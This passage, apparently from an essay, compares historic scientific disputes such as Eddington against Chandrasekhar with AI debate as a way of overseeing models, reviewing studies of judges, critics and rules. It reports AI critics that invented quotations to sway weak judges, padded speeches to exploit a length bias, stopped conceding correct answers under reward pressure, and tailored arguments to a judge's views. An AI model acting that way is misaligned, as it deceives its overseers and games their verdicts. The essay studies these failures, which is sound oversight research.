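| Eddington and Pauling kept changing their case | Commit to one step the judge can check | Only in part, on code and logic puzzles |
| Listeners relied on one another's opinions | Have judges vote separately | Yes, but it added little |

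### Hiding who is speaking

McCrea let the matter go because Eddington was satisfied. He could not have had that reason if the astronomers had read two unsigned papers in January 1935. Names and labels also sway AI judges, so hiding them removes a known source of error. But an unsigned paper would still have contained Eddington's joke about wedlock, his confidence and his appeal to absurdity. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, the debaters' style shifted verdicts even though they were anonymous.

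Debaters can also bring prestige back into a debate by citing someone prestigious. An anonymous critic in 1986 could have written that a Nobel laureate in chemistry thought the alloys were twinned. A stricter rule would let debaters use an expert's reasons but not the expert's name. Nobody has tested that rule, and its drawback is that an expert's opinion is sometimes the best evidence a judge has.

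### Giving both sides a turn

The closest test of this rule compares a debate with a single adviser whom nobody contradicts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on Covid-19 and half of whom doubted it. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as whether homemade masks block less than surgical ones, before and after three rounds of argument. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides in the debates, while a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side in the other sessions. The AI advisers could cite scientific sources, and participants could ask them questions.

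| Judges | Right before and after a debate | Right before and after one adviser | Debate's final lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Its advantage over the single adviser was not statistically significant for the sceptics, because the adviser helped them too. The team also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

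A lone adviser did the most harm when it was wrong and the judge had started out right. Judges gave up the right answer in about half of these 140 sessions.

These figures also give a rough idea of when it is better to trust an authority. The adviser was right only about half the time, and a famous scientist is usually right more often. About 84% of judges reached the right answer when the adviser was right, and about 37% when it was wrong. If judges reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, one that was right more than about 70% of the time would have helped them more than the debate did. Eddington was probably that reliable about stars but not about electrons.

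A second study with people had a similar result. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the debaters had no sources that the judges lacked, and the topics were less familiar, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but a single adviser did not help. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%.

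Even when each side gets a turn, the order of speaking can affect the verdict. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI judge favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings of models when the debaters took turns. The people in Liu and colleagues' study leaned towards the first speaker, choosing the side that used a rhetorical trick 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. Researchers can avoid the problem by having both debaters write at the same time and showing the speeches in both orders.

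Chandrasekhar complained that he could not answer Eddington, so it matters whether a rebuttal changes verdicts. Kenton and colleagues saw no benefit from adding a rebuttal when they used their usual judge. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, a rebuttal made the judge more reliable and improved the model's accuracy. Most astronomers in 1935 were weak judges of quantum theory, so a reply might have helped them, but this extrapolates from maths problems to a scientific meeting.

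Without word limits, Kenton and colleagues' critic wrote longer and longer speeches and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Møller and Chandrasekhar, for example, needed a whole paper to answer Eddington.

### Restating the other side's argument

In 1939 Pryce got Eddington to approve a summary of Eddington's argument before asking Dirac about it. None of these AI debate experiments required debaters to approve summaries of their arguments, so the case for such a rule rests on one evening that only Chandrasekhar described.

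Requiring a critic to summarise the solution to the other debater's satisfaction would address a real problem in AI debate, though. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution it was attacking or falsely claimed that the other side had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. The rule would make these tactics harder.

A debater who is losing could reject every summary, just as Eddington turned against Pryce's summary once Dirac disagreed. The rule would need a limit. After two attempts, for example, the judge could compare the summary with the original and decide whether it was fair, which is usually easier than deciding who is right.

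A fair summary also needs a reader who can judge the argument. Pryce's summary worked because Dirac was in the room, and an astronomer who read it might still have sided with Eddington.

### One step that the judge can check

In the scheme that Irving and colleagues proposed, debaters narrow a dispute until the judge can check what remains. Eddington did not object to Chandrasekhar's mathematics, so the debaters would have set aside the stars themselves and argued about the pressure of fast electrons in a closed box. Eddington's argument about standing waves narrows the question further, to whether standing waves and travelling waves give the same number of electron states.

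A judge could check a simple version by hand. In a one-dimensional box of length L, a travelling wave can have a momentum of 0, ±h/L, ±2h/L and so on. A standing wave can have a momentum of h/2L, 2h/2L, 3h/2L and so on. Up to a momentum of 5h/L, there are 11 travelling waves and 10 standing waves. Up to 500h/L, there are 1,001 and 1,000. The counts never differ by more than one, which is far too little to change the pressure inside a star.

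Eddington moved his objection from standing waves to the exclusion principle, the shape of the container and the Lorentz transformation. To prevent such shifts, the rules of AI debate would have to make debaters commit to a step in advance and lose if that step fails.

This could punish a debater who is right. Chandrasekhar's first value for the limiting mass was more than a third too low because he had assumed the wrong composition. An opponent who chose to dispute that assumption would have won, although the limit exists. Kenton and colleagues mention a related difficulty. Their judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, so it might still have to solve the problem itself after finding a flaw in the reasoning.

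For quasicrystals, the disputed step would have been the exact positions of the diffraction peaks. Before the measurement, Pauling would have had to state the size of his unit and how far each peak could lie from its predicted position. When he went from 820 atoms in 1987 to complexes of about 5,000 in 1989, the judge would have recorded the old claim as defeated and the larger unit as a new claim. This would have made his retreat easier to see, though it would not have ruled out every larger unit.

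A checkable step helps only if the judge checks it. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who could not see the text under discussion, while Zachary Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit when the judge could see everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied what determines whether debate helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. A strong model answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged it.

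Debate beat a single adviser in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better at this, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's claims. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, rather like McCrea in 1935. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the team did not test subjects where checking is harder.

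Rebuttals made almost no difference in this study. In the three successful pairings, the judges gave the same verdict with and without them 94% to 99% of the time. A judge that has already tested the critic's claim gains little from more argument.

### Letting judges vote separately

Milne changed his mind within hours of watching an audience side with Eddington. Separate votes would keep judges from influencing one another, but there is little evidence that they improve verdicts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, majority votes by people who had read a debate were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 61.3% for individuals in much the same data. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the majority's accuracy to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate barely changed people's accuracy.

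Discussion was more harmful among AI judges that were all copies of one model. In panels of seven copies, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. An audience trained on the same textbook, as many astronomers were on Eddington's, may be more like the panel of copies.

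### Debaters who believe what they say

Unlike Eddington and Pauling, an AI debater often has to argue for a position it would not have chosen. Carro and colleagues tested whether this matters. They gave four AI models 145 moral and opinion questions and recorded the answers each model gave consistently. The models then argued both for and against those answers before an AI judge.

All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own answers, which somewhat supports the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when another model, GPT-5, compared individual arguments outside the debate, it rated those that went against the debater's own answer as clearer and more relevant. A judge who scores the quality of the writing could therefore favour the less sincere side.

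A debater's sincerity helps a judge find the truth only if the debater's belief is true, and Eddington sincerely believed something false. The questions in this study had no agreed answers, so it cannot show whether the more persuasive side was right. The judge also chose the same side of a question in about 85% of debates, whichever models were arguing. The judge's own leanings, or the strength of one side's case, seem to have mattered more than which models were debating.

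When the team described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's own answer, the model often chose to argue for the judge's side. That is a reason to hide the judge's views from the debaters, as well as the debaters' names from the judge. However, the AI judges in the Covid study were slightly more accurate when the debaters knew the judges' views (78.5%) than when they didn't (77.3%), so it is unclear whether hiding those views would help.

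### Where the comparison breaks down

In most of these experiments, the same model argued both sides. Neither debater is then more famous or senior than the other, which removes the most obvious problem of 1935. But both debaters also have the same gaps in their knowledge. A copy of Eddington could have argued for the limiting mass against him, but it would not have known why his argument about standing waves fails. Chandrasekhar's side needed people who understood Dirac's theory better than Eddington did.

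Training can also make a critic less willing to concede than Pauling, who by Steinhardt's account conceded in private. Kenton and colleagues told their critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because its reward depended on the judge rejecting the answer.

The judge may be weaker than any astronomer of 1935, who could write to a physicist, read the replies in the journal and reconsider over several years. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, the judge had about 600 words of debate to read, and the poor results of the smallest AI models suggest that this is sometimes worse than no debate.

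A more basic limit is that debate cannot supply evidence that nobody has yet collected. The dispute over electron pressure suited a debate because the answer followed from a theory that physicists had already tested. The dispute over quasicrystals ended because of new alloys and larger grains. In 1985 even a perfect judge could not have ruled out an icosahedral glass. At best, a debate could have identified the experiment that would decide the matter. The experiments on AI debate do not test this situation, because they use questions that already have answers or questions that have none.

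### Should a judge be able to answer "undecided"?

In January 1935, an astronomer who did not know quantum theory had no good way to choose between the two speakers, and "undecided" would have been an honest verdict. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, people reported how confident they were after a debate. Verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75.0% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the total. The remaining verdicts must have been right about 56% of the time, not much better than guessing. Anyone who has to act on a single verdict would want to know how confident the judge was.

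Judges also have to recognise when they are unsure. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is 0 for perfect judgement and 0.25 for someone who always reports 50% confidence. Their judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing one adviser, so the advised judges would have scored better by always reporting 50%. If the astronomers in Paris were similar, many would have felt too sure to answer "undecided" after listening to Eddington for an hour.

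Obscurity can help a debater whether or not the judge is allowed to answer "undecided". The usual worry is about allowing that answer. Eddington's argument was hard to follow and Pauling could always enlarge his unit cell, so either might have kept a judge undecided for years. But if a judge who understands neither side is forced to choose, the judge has to guess, and the obscure debater wins half the time.

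The objection is stronger when verdicts are used to train a model. A judge who is right 56% of the time is a poor guide in any single debate, but over thousands of debates will reward the truth more often than not, as long as the mistakes are not systematic. Answering "undecided" throws that information away. Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary training runs that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, though they give few details. In their main runs, they registered doubt without allowing draws by asking the judge for eight separate verdicts and splitting the reward accordingly, so a debater who won six received 0.75.

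Allowing "undecided" therefore seems sensible when people will act on a single verdict, as does splitting the reward in training. This judgement rests on separate results, since none of these studies compared the two approaches directly. An undecided verdict is also not neutral in practice. Astronomers waiting for better evidence about heavy stars could keep assuming that every star ends as a white dwarf, which was the conclusion Eddington wanted.
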